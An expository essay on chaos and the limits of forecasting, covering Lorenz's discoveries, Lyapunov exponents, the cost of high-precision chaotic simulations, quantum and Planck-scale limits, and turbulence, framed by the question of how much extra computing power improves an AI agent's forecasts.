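# Chaos and the limits of forecasting: how much foresight more computing power can buy

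## What a forecast needs, and why chaos matters to the value of computing power

Chaos is behaviour that follows exact laws but looks random. Weather is chaotic, and so is the path of a ball bouncing down through a field of pins. In a chaotic system, a tiny error about the present grows until the forecast is useless, and this limits how far ahead anyone can predict what the system will do.

That limit bears on a claim about advanced AI, that compute (computing power, counted in arithmetic operations) helps an agent with almost any goal. Agents achieve more with good plans, and good plans depend on good forecasts of what each possible action would lead to. If more compute gives better forecasts, nearly every agent has a reason to gather compute. Chaos seems to weaken the link between compute and forecasts. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that chaotic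 systems offer diminishing returns to intelligence, because an agent that cannot predict better cannot use better predictions to plan.

How much further ahead does a forecast reach with more compute? And what does the answer imply for an agent deciding whether to acquire processors or something else, such as instruments?

### Laplace's ideal predictor

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave the optimistic view its classic form in 1814. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation, 1902), he imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the situation of everything in it at one instant, and that was vast enough to analyse all these data. Nothing in the past or future would be uncertain to it. Laplace held that a molecule of air follows its path as strictly as a planet does, and that the two look different only because of our ignorance. Later writers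 call this intelligence Laplace's demon.

The modern way to put the idea uses the notion of a dynamical system: a set of possible states, together with a rule that carries each state to a later one. A state is a list of numbers complete enough for the rule to work on. For a model pendulum, as Edward Lorenz explains in *The Essence of Chaos* (1993), the position and speed of the bob will do, whereas a fairly realistic breaking wave would take dozens or hundreds of numbers. The system is deterministic if only one future can follow from any given state. Write $x_0$ for the state now and $\varphi_t$ for the rule that takes the system forward by a time $t$. The state at that later time is then

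$$x_t = \varphi_t(x_0).$$

To use the formula, a forecaster needs a starting state, a rule and a way to compute the result. *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (Frigg, Bradley and colleagues, 2014) defines the demon as knowing the true starting state $x_0$ and the true rule $\varphi$, and being able to compute $\varphi_t(x_0)$ for any $t$ arbitrarily fast. An ordinary forecaster has measurements, a model and a computer, all of them imperfect. How much extra computing power helps therefore depends on which of these is limiting the forecast.

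### Small differences that grow

The mathematician Henri Poincaré was as much a determinist as Laplace. In *Chance*, Poincaré (1908) granted that an infinitely powerful and well-informed mind could have foreseen everything. But he argued that people would know the present only approximately, even if they fully knew the laws of nature, and that a small error about the present can grow into a large error about the future. In his example, meteorologists can see that the air over some region is unstable and that a cyclone will form, but they can't tell where it will strike. A tenth of a degree more or less at one point determines which districts it will ravage, and their observations are too sparse and too coarse to detect that difference.

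This is now called sensitive dependence, meaning that two almost identical starting states become completely different after a finite time. Lorenz illustrates it using an old-fashioned pinball machine with only fixed pins. Two balls leave a pin in slightly different directions and reach the next one at slightly different points, so one may hit it squarely while the other glances off. The angle between their paths can easily grow tenfold at each pin. A player who judges the direction by eye, to within a degree or so, cannot tell which pin the ball will strike third or fourth. Electronic equipment accurate to a thousandth of a degree would let the player predict two or three pins further.

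In the pinball machine the error multiplies at each pin, so a measurement ten times better extends the forecast by only one pin. For the minor planets, another of Poincaré's examples, the error grows only in proportion to time. If an astronomer's figure for such a planet's daily motion is wrong by a thousandth of a second of arc, the predicted position is off by one second of arc after three years, by a degree after ten thousand years, and by a full circle after three or four million years. A measurement ten times better therefore gives a forecast that lasts ten times as long.

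Lorenz, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, discovered sensitive dependence by accident. He wanted to test whether a popular kind of statistical formula could forecast as well as any other method, which required artificial weather that never repeated itself. He eventually produced it with twelve equations, on a computer the size of a large desk that took about a minute to simulate a day. Lorenz recalls once deciding to look at a stretch of this weather in more detail. He typed in a line of numbers from an earlier printout, restarted the machine and went for a cup of coffee. When he came back an hour later, the machine had simulated about two months, and the numbers it was printing were nothing like those in the earlier printout.

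He suspected a weak vacuum tube. But the new run had begun by repeating the old one. It had then drifted from it by a unit in the last decimal place, later in the place before that, and the difference had gone on doubling about every four days until no resemblance remained, somewhere in the second month. The printout showed only three decimal places, while the machine had been calculating with more. Lorenz had restarted it from rounded numbers. (He mentioned the episode at a meeting in Tokyo in 1960, so the date of 1961 that popular accounts often give is too late.)

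The arithmetic fits his recollection. Rounding to three decimals leaves an error of at most 0.0005. Ten doublings take forty days and multiply that error by 1,024, to about 0.5. Retellings disagree about the digits. APS (the American Physical Society) gives .506127 cut to .506, while the Dartmouth Alumni Magazine gives 0.785329 cut to 0.785. With either number, the error after forty days would be about as large as the quantity itself.

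The accident was an unusually clean experiment because the two runs used the same equations and the same computer and differed only in their starting points. Forecasters call such a difference initial-condition error, meaning the gap between the true present state and the state from which the forecast starts. Real forecasts always have some, because instruments have finite precision and weather stations don't measure the air between them.

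In *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, Lorenz (1963) then gave an argument that does not depend on any one computer run. A system whose variables stay within fixed bounds must eventually come arbitrarily close to a state it has already been in, because the bounds leave room for only so many states that differ from one another by more than a given amount. If neighbouring states stayed close together, the second visit would be followed by nearly the same events as the first, and the system would settle into a pattern that repeats, at least approximately. So a bounded system that never settles into such a pattern must drive neighbouring states apart. The paper supported this with a simplified three-equation model of fluid heated from below, whose computed solutions behaved this way.

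Lorenz was cautious about applying his mathematical results to the atmosphere. Observations over a limited time can't prove that the atmosphere never repeats itself, and it is uncertain whether the atmosphere is deterministic or finite. With these reservations, he concluded that precise forecasts of the sufficiently distant future are impossible by any method unless present conditions are known exactly.

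### When the model or the computer falls short

Slightly wrong equations can ruin a forecast even when the measurements are perfect. Model error is error from wrong or incomplete equations, or from a coarse grid, rather than from the starting state. Frigg and colleagues illustrate it with an imaginary pond of fish. Let $r$ be the population as a fraction of the most the pond can hold. The forecaster's model predicts that next week's value will be $4r(1-r)$. The true rule mixes nine parts of that formula with one part of another curve with a similar shape. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's one-week prediction is never off by more than about 0.005.

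They then ran an ensemble, which is a set of many forecasts from slightly different starting states, used to estimate probabilities. They started the model and the true rule from the same 1,024 values. The two sets of results overlapped fairly well after two weeks and after four. After eight weeks they had almost nothing in common, and the model gave high probability to outcomes that did not occur, even though the forecaster in the story has unlimited computing power. This is about what one would expect, since errors in this model double on average every week, and eight doublings turn an error of 0.005 into more than the whole scale.

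The ensemble that used the true rule kept giving sound probabilities, even though no single forecast in it could be trusted. Frigg and colleagues conclude that model error is worse for a forecaster than sensitive dependence, because an ensemble can allow for uncertainty about the starting conditions, while no comparable remedy exists for wrong equations. Other philosophers deny that this threatens practical weather forecasting, and a single made-up fish population is weak support for such a general claim. The example does show that a good model can be what a forecaster lacks.

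Sometimes computation is the scarce input to a forecast. When Halley's comet was due back around 1759, astronomers had Newton's law of gravity and records of the comet's earlier visits. They still had to calculate how Jupiter and Saturn would disturb its path. The mathematician Alexis Clairaut did so, after what Laplace calls immense calculations, and predicted that the comet would come closest to the sun at about the beginning of April 1759. By Laplace's account, observation confirmed the prediction. More computing power would have given Clairaut his answer sooner, and the comet's motion was regular enough for that answer to be useful.

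Compute also affects the other two inputs. The equations for a fluid describe it at every point, but a computer can only handle values on a finite grid. A faster computer can use a finer grid, which reduces the model error. Estimating the present state also takes calculation, through a process called data assimilation that combines observations with a model. More compute can extract more information from the measurements, but the measurements still have to be made.

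### Chance, complexity and ignorance

Chaos is easy to confuse with randomness. Lorenz calls a process random if more than one thing can happen next, and deterministic if only one can. His artificial weather was deterministic, so anyone could have "predicted" it perfectly by running the program again from the unrounded numbers, whereas nobody can rerun a coin toss that way. Real systems may not be fully deterministic. A flag in the wind is subject to small disturbances that may be truly random, and Quanta Magazine's *'Next-Level' Chaos Traces the True Limit of Predictability* (2025) points out that an unmeasured quantum particle has no precise position, so even Laplace's demon couldn't know it. As a working rule, Lorenz calls a real system chaotic if it would still look random with all its true randomness removed.

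Chaos does not require complexity either. Lorenz's 1963 model was chaotic with only three variables. Many things are unpredictable because they have too many causes to follow, which is how Poincaré explained the scatter of raindrops on a pavement: a thousand small air currents had carried them. But a complex system can still be predictable in some respects. Nobody could track each of the countless colliding molecules in a vessel of gas, yet the pressure of the gas follows a simple law.

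Ignorance of a law also differs from chaos, because it ends when someone finds the law. Poincaré remarks that a physicist who discovers the law behind a phenomenon on Tuesday would not have said on Monday that it happened by chance. In a chaotic system, the law may be completely known, as it was to Lorenz, who had written the equations himself, but forecasting remains difficult because any uncertainty about the state keeps growing. Poincaré also noticed that some knowledge does not depend on removing that uncertainty. The manager of a life insurance company doesn't know when each customer will die, but he still pays a dividend every year, and it would not change if a far-sighted doctor told him.

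Undecidability is a further limit that no amount of computing power would remove. In 1990 the physicist Cris Moore designed a theoretical pinball machine whose ball carries out a computation as it bounces. Quanta Magazine reports that no general procedure can decide whether the ball will ever leave the machine, even with exact knowledge of its starting position and unlimited computing power. The proof assumes that the player can place the ball with infinite precision, which is impossible with a real object. David Wolpert, who studies the limits of knowledge at the Santa Fe Institute, told the magazine that such results are profound but have no implications for humans. Chaos is the more pressing problem for forecasts of real weather or societies.

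### How far ahead

Forecasts can be judged against long-run statistics like the insurance manager's. A forecast's lead time is the interval between issuing it and the moment it refers to. The forecast horizon is the lead time after which a forecast of a particular outcome is no better than a guess from those statistics. For example, a forecast of rain on a particular day is past its horizon when it does no better than a guess based on the share of such days on which it rained in the past. Statistical knowledge can remain valid beyond the horizon, but Heninger and Johnson note that in some chaotic systems the statistics themselves change unpredictably.

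The practical limit is how far ahead we can forecast with present observations and models. The intrinsic limit is how far ahead we could forecast with a near-perfect model and almost no error in the initial conditions. If the intrinsic limit is longer, better instruments, better equations or more computing power could still extend forecasts.

Forecasts do not obviously have an intrinsic limit. As Physics Today explains, one can predict Lorenz's three-equation system as far ahead as one likes by making the initial error small enough, although each extension requires a great deal more precision. In 1969 Lorenz described systems, based on the equations of fluid motion, that plausibly cannot be predicted arbitrarily far ahead, however small the initial error. His 1963 paper gave no figure for the atmosphere. He wrote that the range of a forecast could conceivably be "a few days or a few centuries",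 and suggested estimating it by computing pairs of solutions from nearly identical starting points and measuring how fast they separate.

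## How small errors grow in simple chaotic systems, and what extra precision costs

In a simple chaotic system, the experiment Lorenz suggested gives one number, the Lyapunov exponent, which leads directly to a formula for the forecast horizon.

The Lyapunov exponent, written $\lambda$, is the average exponential rate at which a very small error grows. An error of initial size $\varepsilon_0$ grows in a time $t$ to about

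$$\varepsilon(t) = \varepsilon_0 e^{\lambda t}.$$

In a chaotic system $\lambda$ is positive. Its inverse, $1/\lambda$, is the Lyapunov time, during which an error grows by a factor of about 2.7. Suppose a forecast stays useful until its error reaches some tolerance $\delta$. Setting $\varepsilon(T) = \delta$ and taking logarithms gives

$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\delta}{\varepsilon_0}.$$

When $\delta$ is as large as the ordinary variation of the quantity, $T$ is the forecast horizon. The formula doesn't apply beyond that point because the error can't grow any further.

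Each tenfold cut in the initial error adds the same amount of time to the horizon, $\ln 10/\lambda$ or about 2.3 Lyapunov times, so the fortieth correct digit extends the forecast as much as the first. In Lorenz's simulated weather, errors doubled about every four days, so each extra decimal digit added about 13 days. If he had typed in six decimals instead of three, his second run would have followed the first for about 40 days longer.

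### A map and a pinball table

Guinn (2020), in *Limits of the Technological Singularity*, works through a very small example to argue that a superintelligence would see only modestly further ahead than people do. The rule is to square a number and subtract 1.9:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t^2 - 1.9.$$

Starting from 0.5, the next values are −1.65 and 0.8225, and the sequence oscillates without ever repeating. If $x$ is off by a small amount $\varepsilon$, its square is off by about $2x\varepsilon$, so each step multiplies the size of the error by about $|2x|$. Over the first ten steps from 0.5, this multiplier varies between about 0.6 and 3.5. The error shrinks at two of the steps, but over all ten it grows about 186 times, an average factor of 1.69 a step. The Lyapunov exponent is the logarithm of this average factor over a very long run.

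Guinn treats $x$ as a position in metres and supposes that someone measures it to within one angstrom ($10^{-10}$ m, roughly the width of an atom). The forecast is then wrong by more than 50% after 49 steps. With a measurement a million times finer, that happens after 74 steps. Six more digits therefore extend the forecast by 25 steps, or about 4.2 steps a digit, which implies that errors grow by a factor of about 1.74 a step. Guinn also tries the Planck length, about $1.6 \times 10^{-35}$ m, below which he assumes that no measurement is possible. That is about 25 digits finer than an angstrom, and the forecast reaches 3.14 times as far, to about step 154. This matches the rate of 4.2 steps a digit almost exactly.

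Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, does a similar calculation for an idealised table. A ball moves without friction between three round disks of radius $R$, which stand at least a distance $L$ apart. If the ball's path passes a distance $b$ to one side of a disk's centre, the ball strikes the disk at an angle $\theta$ given by $b = R\sin\theta$. Now shift the path sideways by a tiny amount $db$. The angle changes by $d\theta = db/(R\cos\theta)$, and the direction in which the ball leaves changes by twice as much, because it bounces off at the same angle at which it arrived. By the next disk the two paths are at least $2L\,d\theta$ apart. Since $\cos\theta$ is never more than 1, the new error satisfies

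$$db_1 \geq \frac{2L}{R}\,db_0.$$

With $R = 2$ cm and $L = 5$ cm, the error grows at least fivefold at each bounce. An error the width of an atom becomes $5^{12} \times 10^{-10}$ m, or 2.4 cm, after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so if two balls started an atom's width apart, one could hit the next disk in the centre while the other missed it. Each extra digit of precision extends the forecast by at most 1.4 bounces.

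### Slow chaos

A chaotic system can stay predictable for a long time. The planets' orbits are chaotic, with a Lyapunov time of about 5 million years, according to Boekholt, Portegies Zwart and Valtonen (2020) in *Gargantuan chaotic gravitational three-body systems and their irreversibility to the Planck length*. They estimate that, given present uncertainties about the orbits, the solar system can be forecast only a few million years ahead. Over a century, chaos multiplies an error by only about 1.00002, so almanac makers can ignore it.

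The same formula covers all of these systems, but the value of a digit differs enormously between them:

| System | Growth of a small error | Gain from one more decimal digit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model fish pond | doubles each week | 3.3 weeks |
| Lorenz's twelve-equation weather | doubles every 4 days | 13 days |
| The map $x^2 - 1.9$ | 1.74-fold each step | 4.2 steps |
| Pinball between three disks | at least fivefold each bounce | at most 1.4 bounces |
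| Solar system | 2.7-fold in 5 million years | 11.5 million years |

### Computing from an exact starting point

Computers add errors of their own because they round every number they store, and a chaotic system amplifies these errors just as it amplifies measurement errors. *On the mathematically reliable long-term simulation of chaotic solutions of Lorenz equation* (Liao and Wang, 2013) cites tests of 29 standard numerical methods on Lorenz's three equations of 1963, all started from the same point. In single precision, which keeps about 7 digits, the methods agreed with one another only up to about $t = 17$ in the model's units of time. In double precision, which keeps about 16 digits, they agreed up to about $t = 35$.

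A program can carry more digits than that. Wang and Li (2014), in *On the relation between reliable computation time, float-point precision*, worked out how many it needs. They added up the rounding errors from every step, each amplified over the time that remained. The earliest errors have the longest to grow and so dominate the total, which therefore behaves much like a single initial error. For a program that keeps $K$ decimal digits, the reliable time is

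$$T = \frac{\ln 10}{\lambda}K + C,$$

where $C$ is a constant. For the Lorenz equations $\lambda$ is 0.906, so each digit should buy 2.51 units of time, and numerical experiments gave 2.50. The predicted slope also matched experiments on four other chaotic systems, whose exponents ranged from 0.076 to 11.5.

Liao and Wang took this approach as far as $t = 10{,}000$. Errors grow about $10^{4000}$-fold over that time, so they carried 4,180 digits. To make the time-stepping equally accurate, they wrote the solution at each step of 0.01 as a Taylor series, a sum of ever higher powers of the step length, and kept terms up to the 3,500th power. The run took 220.92 hours, just over nine days, on 1,200 processors of a Chinese supercomputer. They confirmed the result by repeating the run with 4,515 digits and a series of order 3,600.

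The high order of the series was essential. Liao and Wang report that even reaching $t = 1{,}000$ with a standard fourth-order method would take about $3.1 \times 10^{160}$ years. A fixed-order method can become more accurate only by taking shorter steps, and the number of steps it needs grows exponentially with $T$. If the order rises with $T$, the steps can stay the same length.

*On the efficient parallel computing of long term reliable trajectories* (Hristov, Hristova and colleagues, 2021) provides most of what is needed to estimate how fast the computation grows with the length of the trajectory, $T$. The order of the series and the number of digits both rise roughly in proportion to $T$. Computing a series of order $N$ takes a number of operations proportional to $N^2$ at each step, and the number of steps is proportional to $T$, so the number of operations grows as $T^3$. Most of the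 work is multiplying very long numbers, and the work needed to multiply two numbers of $K$ digits grows as something between roughly $K$ and $K^2$, depending on the method. The total computation should therefore grow as something between $T^4$ and $T^5$.

Liao and Wang's timings are consistent with this. They computed three trajectories to $t = 1{,}000$ on 8 processors within an hour and a half, which comes to 4 processor-hours per trajectory if that time covers all three, or 12 if it covers only one. The run to $t = 10{,}000$ took about 265,000 processor-hours. A horizon ten times as long therefore took between 22,000 and 66,000 times as much processor time, which means that processor time grew as the horizon to a power of 4.3 to 4.8. This check is rough, because the short runs carried more digits than they needed and the long one probably lost time to coordination between its 1,200 processors.

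If the compute required grows as the forecast horizon raised to a power between 4 and 5, ten times the compute makes the horizon 1.6 to 1.8 times as long, and a million times the compute makes it 16 to 32 times as long. Returns diminish, but far less severely than if the horizon grew with the logarithm of compute.

Better programming reduces the computing time further without changing the power much. Qin and Liao (2023), in *A Self-Adaptive Algorithm of the Clean Numerical Simulation (CNS) for Chaos*, repeated the run to $t = 10{,}000$ in 37.2 hours on the same number of processors, though on a different supercomputer. Matching the length of each step to the precision of the arithmetic brought the time down to 96.8 hours. Dropping digits as the run went on brought it down to 37.2, since a rounding error made near the end has little time to grow. Hristov and colleagues reached $t = 11{,}000$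 with less than a quarter of the processor time that Liao and Wang used.

All of this assumes a starting point that is exact to thousands of digits. A mathematician can choose one, but physical systems don't provide one. Liao and Wang considered what would happen if the Lorenz equations described real air, whose temperature fluctuates slightly because its molecules move at random. For a trillion cubic metres of air at room temperature, they put this fluctuation at about one part in $10^{19}$. They then ran the equations from three starting points that differed by $10^{-20}$ in one variable. The three solutions agreed up to about $t = 51$ and then separated, as expected if each of the twenty digits adds 2.5 units of time.

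The three equations drastically simplify a heated fluid, so the figure of 51 does not describe the atmosphere. But the long computation needs 4,000 digits and the air could supply only about 20, a gap so wide that a more realistic model is unlikely to close it.

### Finer grids and limited measurements

Weather and other fluid simulations do not spend their compute on thousands of extra digits. Mostly they spend it on finer grids, and the return is much worse. Suppose the error from a grid of spacing $h$ is proportional to $h^p$, where $p$ depends on the numerical method. Halving the spacing in three dimensions multiplies the number of grid points by eight, and the time step usually has to be halved too, so the cost rises sixteenfold. Compute $C$ is then proportional to $h^{-4}$, and the error to $C^{-p/4}$. Putting this into the formula for the horizon gives

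$$T = \frac{p}{4\lambda}\ln C + \text{constant}.$$

With $p = 2$, each hundredfold increase in compute adds one decimal digit of precision, which extends the forecast by 2.3 Lyapunov times. A study cited by Liao and Wang provides some experimental support for this logarithmic relationship. In that study, the time until two simulations separated varied in proportion to the logarithm of the time step. However, the formula assumes that $\lambda$ stays the same as the grid gets finer, which is not true in turbulence, where small swirls evolve faster than large ones.

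Real forecasts suffer from measurement errors and computing errors together. As a rough approximation, the two add:

$$T \approx \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\delta}{\varepsilon_{\text{measured}} + \varepsilon_{\text{computed}}}.$$

Once the computing error is much smaller than the measurement error, reducing it further barely improves the forecast. If a physical device obeyed the Lorenz equations exactly and an instrument read its state to six digits, the measurement would limit the forecast to about 15 units of time. Ordinary double precision, which any laptop has, is already enough for about 35. A supercomputer that carried 4,180 digits would still be limited to about 15, because it would start from the same slightly wrong measurement.

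More computing power can still help a little by combining many noisy readings of the same device, until it has extracted all the information they contain.

### Bits lost per unit of time

Bits are a convenient unit for that information because halving the error in a number takes one more binary digit. In a system with a single variable, errors grow by a factor of $e^{\lambda}$ per unit of time, so the initial measurement loses $\lambda/\ln 2$ useful bits in that time. This rate of loss is the system's entropy rate. If errors can grow in several independent directions, the rates for those directions add up. A measurement loses one bit a week in the model fish pond, about 0.8 bits a step in Guinn's map, and at least 2.3 bits a bounce on the pinball table.

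*Computational Complexity of Iterated Maps on the Interval (Extended Abstract)* (Spandl, 2010) shows that for maps of one variable, the number of bits a program must carry, divided by the number of steps, approaches $\lambda/\ln 2$ as the run gets longer.

Reaching that rate takes a good algorithm. A simple method guarantees a result by computing an upper and a lower bound for the number at every step. For the pond's rule $4r(1-r)$, the gap between the bounds grows fourfold each week, which uses up two bits of precision instead of one. For gentler versions of the rule, in which the population settles down to a steady value, the gap still grows exponentially, although the true errors shrink. Spandl's improved program tracks how the rule stretches errors near the current value, and the precision it needs follows the Lyapunov exponent. So a clumsy method can make a system look less predictable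 than it is. Better algorithms can remove this extra loss of precision, but not the loss set by the entropy rate.

New measurements can replace the lost bits, but more computing alone can't, because calculation doesn't add information about the state of the world. To keep a forecast equally sharp over time, a forecaster needs new information at the entropy rate or faster. For the Lorenz equations, this is only about 1.3 bits per unit of time. It is much easier to follow a chaotic system closely with repeated measurements than to forecast it far ahead from a single one.

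### Quantum and Planck-scale floors

Quantum mechanics appears to limit how precise measurements can become. In *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse*, Albrecht and Phillips (2012) estimate how soon this limit would matter. They start with the smallest sideways uncertainty a moving ball can have under Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, by which a more exact position means a less exact momentum, and calculate how collisions amplify it. For billiard balls, the starting uncertainty is about $5 \times 10^{-17}$ m. After 8 collisions, the uncertainty is too large for anyone to predict which ball will be hit next. Bumper cars reach this point after 25 collisions, and molecules of air or water in less than one.

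Albrecht and Phillips extend the argument to a coin toss. The timing of signals in human nerves varies by about a millisecond, which changes the coin's rotation by about half a turn. They trace this variation to molecules jostling in water, and so to quantum uncertainty. They call this a plausibility argument and acknowledge that their model of the toss leaves things out.

Their billiard figure also provides a check on Heninger's pinball argument. Heninger concludes that no intelligence, however great, could predict the ball for more than 12 bounces, because the uncertainty principle makes it impossible to place the ball more precisely than the width of an atom. But the quantum limit for a billiard ball is about two million times smaller than an atom. If the limit for a pinball is similar, fivefold growth allows about nine more bounces, or 21 in all. The uncertainty principle therefore doesn't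 set the limit at 12. Heat and tiny flaws in the ball and disks might, and Heninger mentions both kinds of disturbance. His broader point survives the correction, since there is still a ceiling and it is still low. (The essay *chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* accepts that chaos sets limits but denies that they would stop a superintelligence from outsmarting humanity.)

Some researchers assume a far smaller minimum error, the Planck length, where quantum effects and gravity should both be strong. *A Deterministic Model of Free Will* (2025) calculates that an error of this size would make a billiard ball's direction completely uncertain after about 16 collisions. That is only twice Albrecht and Phillips's figure, although the initial error is about 18 orders of magnitude smaller. On Heninger's table, a Planck-length error would allow prediction for about 47 bounces. The forecast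 horizon depends on the logarithm of the initial error, so the exact minimum has little effect on it.

Boekholt and colleagues looked for Planck-scale limits in the motion of three bodies under gravity. They simulated 1,212 arrangements of three equal masses, released from rest. The three bodies move chaotically until one escapes and leaves the other two as a pair. They ran each simulation forward to the escape and then backward. Newton's equations work the same forward and backward in time, so an accurate enough run should return to its starting point. If it didn't, numerical errors had grown too large before the escape.

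At about double precision, roughly half of the runs failed this test. The share fell slowly as precision rose, and on the curve Boekholt and colleagues fitted, ten extra digits roughly halved it. They then applied the curve to trios of black holes, each with a million times the mass of the sun, starting about a parsec (3.3 light years) apart. A parsec is about $10^{51}$ Planck lengths. Up to 5% of these trios would need starting positions specified more finely than the Planck length, and Boekholt and colleagues call them fundamentally unpredictable.

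The simulations behind the 5% figure went well beyond the precision in question, to a tolerance of $10^{-70}$, so the figure is not a wild extrapolation. It applies only to trios with no overall rotation, and it relies on Newton's theory of gravity. It also means that for at least 95% of these trios, a sufficiently exact starting point would determine the outcome. About half of them need no more than ordinary double precision, because they break up before the errors have grown large.

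Nobody has shown that a position has no meaning below the Planck length, because physicists have no tested theory that combines quantum mechanics with gravity. The quantum limits for billiard balls and molecules are better supported, as they follow from well-established physics. If either kind of limit exists, even an ideal observer with unlimited compute has a finite forecast horizon in a system that stays chaotic. For the planets, that horizon would still be very long. With a constant Lyapunov time of 5 million years, a Planck-length error in the Earth's position would take about 530 million years to grow to the Earth's distance from the sun.

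A floor has little bearing on the practical limit, however. Astronomers do not know the position of any black hole to anywhere near a Planck length, so their forecasts fail much earlier. A floor also does not rule out statistical forecasts. When Boekholt and colleagues compared their least and most precise simulations, the same starting arrangement could last for very different times before breaking up. But they found no statistically significant difference between the two overall distributions of lifetimes.

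### Undecidable questions

Moore's theoretical pinball machine is unpredictable in another way, since no general procedure can decide whether its ball will ever leave. This question is undecidable because it has no time limit. With enough digits and compute, one can find where the ball will be after a thousand bounces by simulating each bounce. A forecast for next month also has a time limit, so chaos affects it but undecidability does not.

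*Dual Computational Horizons* (Ganguly, 2025) tries to combine the two limits. Its main proposition is that a consistent, computable reasoning system cannot work out its own maximum prediction horizon for arbitrary deterministic environments with a positive Lyapunov exponent. According to the proof sketch, the reasoner would have to check its predictions for every possible time, which amounts to solving the halting problem. No general procedure can solve that problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop.

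The proposition adds little to what was already known. Ganguly's equations give an explicit horizon, with the same logarithm as the formula for $T$ above, so anyone who knows the exponent, the initial error and the tolerance can calculate an upper limit. The reasoner then has only a finite time to check, so the comparison with the halting problem fails. The comparison might still hold for "arbitrary" environments, where the exponent could be impossible to compute. But that would be undecidability of the kind Moore had already found, and Ganguly does not show how to build the required computation into a chaotic system. He says he claims no new incompleteness results or bounds on dynamical systems. For any particular system, a forecaster can still estimate the horizon with Lorenz's pairs of solutions.

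## Turbulence: why the forecast horizon can stay finite however small the error

The horizon formula for simple chaotic systems assumes that every small error grows at the same exponential rate. In a turbulent fluid, smaller errors grow faster, so shrinking an already tiny error gains very little time. The forecast horizon therefore approaches a finite limit, and better measurements and faster computers barely extend the horizon once it is near that limit.

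### Eddies and how long they last

Turbulence is the irregular swirling of a fast-moving fluid, such as the wind near the ground. The swirls, called eddies, come in many sizes at once. Large eddies break up into smaller ones, which break up in turn, until viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) turns the motion of the smallest into heat. Physicists call this transfer of energy from large eddies to small ones the energy cascade.

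Andrey Kolmogorov published the standard theory of the cascade in 1941. As Clark, Armua and colleagues (2021), in *Critical transition to a non-chaotic regime in isotropic turbulence*, explain, it predicts a range of sizes in which the statistics of the flow depend only on the rate at which the fluid dissipates energy, which is also the rate at which energy passes down the cascade. The usual symbol for this rate, per kilogram of fluid, is $\varepsilon$, which from here on stands for the rate and not for an error. Its units are m²/s³, so there is only one way to combine it with an eddy's size $\ell$ to get a speed, namely $(\varepsilon\ell)^{1/3}$. Dividing the size by this speed gives the eddy turnover time, which is roughly how long an eddy takes to lose its shape:

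$$\tau = \frac{\ell}{(\varepsilon\ell)^{1/3}} = \varepsilon^{-1/3}\,\ell^{2/3}.$$

An eddy one eighth the size of another therefore lasts a quarter as long.

Bandak, Mailybaev and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous stochasticity amplifies even thermal noise to the largest scales of turbulence*, give typical values for the atmospheric boundary layer, the lowest kilometre or so of air. With their $\varepsilon$ of 0.04 m²/s³, an eddy 1 km across moves at about 3.4 m/s and turns over in about five minutes. A 1 m eddy turns over in three seconds. The cascade ends at eddies about half a millimetre across, which last about 0.02 seconds. The Reynolds number, which is the speed of the largest eddies times their size, divided by the viscosity, is about 230 million here. It indicates how wide the range of eddy sizes is.

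### Lorenz's argument

Lorenz (1969), in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, proposed that when a fluid has such a range of eddies, two states that differ by a small observational error become, within a finite time, as different as two states picked at random. He proposed that this time "cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error".

In *Atmospheric predictability*, Leung, Leutbecher and colleagues (2019) retrace Lorenz's calculation. Lorenz sorted the eddies into bands, each covering sizes half as large as the band above, and derived simplified equations for how error energy passes between bands. A tiny error among the smallest eddies grows until the forecast eddies in that band resemble the true ones no more than randomly chosen eddies would. The band is then saturated, and its error can't grow further. But the misplaced small eddies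 push the larger ones around them in the wrong directions, so the error keeps growing in the next band up. Each time a band saturated, Lorenz removed it from the equations, kept its effect on the remaining bands as an outside push, and continued until every band had saturated.

Each step up took about 1.6 times ($2^{2/3}$ times) as long as the step before it, which is also the ratio between the turnover times of neighbouring bands. Suppose the last step, into the band that someone wants to forecast, takes a time $\tau_1$. The step before it took $0.63\,\tau_1$, the one before that $0.40\,\tau_1$, and so on down to the smallest eddies. The total is

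$$T = \tau_1(1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + \dots) = \frac{\tau_1}{1 - 0.63} \approx 2.7\,\tau_1.$$

Each additional band of smaller eddies that a forecaster measures adds a term to the sum, but the terms shrink so quickly that the total never passes $2.7\,\tau_1$, even with infinitely many bands.

Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, gives a similar example with rounder numbers. A weather model with perfect observations forecasts storms seven days ahead, and a more powerful computer then halves the grid spacing. If errors double twice as fast in the newly resolved eddies as in the smallest eddies of the old model, the forecast gains 3.5 days. The next halving gains 1.75 days, and infinitely many halvings would extend the forecast to 14 days. Only an initial error of exactly zero would allow an unlimited forecast. Mathematicians call this a singular limit, because the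 result at zero error is completely different from the result at even the smallest error.

Lorenz gave a talk in 1972 whose title asked whether a butterfly's wings in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas. The phrase "butterfly effect" now usually means sensitive dependence. Palmer, Döring and Seregin (2014) argue in *The real butterfly effect* that Lorenz meant something stronger, a finite limit on how far ahead we can forecast, however small the initial error. Lorenz's three-equation model of 1963 doesn't have the butterfly effect in this strict sense.

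Lorenz also estimated the limits on how far ahead the atmosphere can be forecast: about an hour for motions the size of a cumulus cloud, a few days for ordinary weather systems and a few weeks for the largest patterns.

### What a finer grid gains

Bandak and colleagues measured how long randomness takes to climb from the smallest eddies to eddies of size $\ell$. They used a shell model, a drastically simplified version of turbulence that keeps a single number for each band of sizes. For eddies larger than about 10 cm, the result was

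$$t_r = 3.4\,\varepsilon^{-1/3}\,\ell^{2/3},$$

or 3.4 turnover times. Here $t_r$ is the moment when the uncertainty about eddies of that size reaches half of its maximum, so it serves as a rough forecast horizon. For a 1 km eddy in the boundary layer it is 994 seconds, or about 17 minutes.

Suppose a forecaster knows the flow perfectly down to 100 m and not at all below that. Randomness alone would take 214 seconds to spread up to 100 m and 994 seconds to reach the 1 km eddy. The forecaster's error starts at 100 m, so it reaches the eddy after 994 − 214 = 780 seconds. The same subtraction works for finer grids, but each tenfold refinement requires about 10,000 times the compute.

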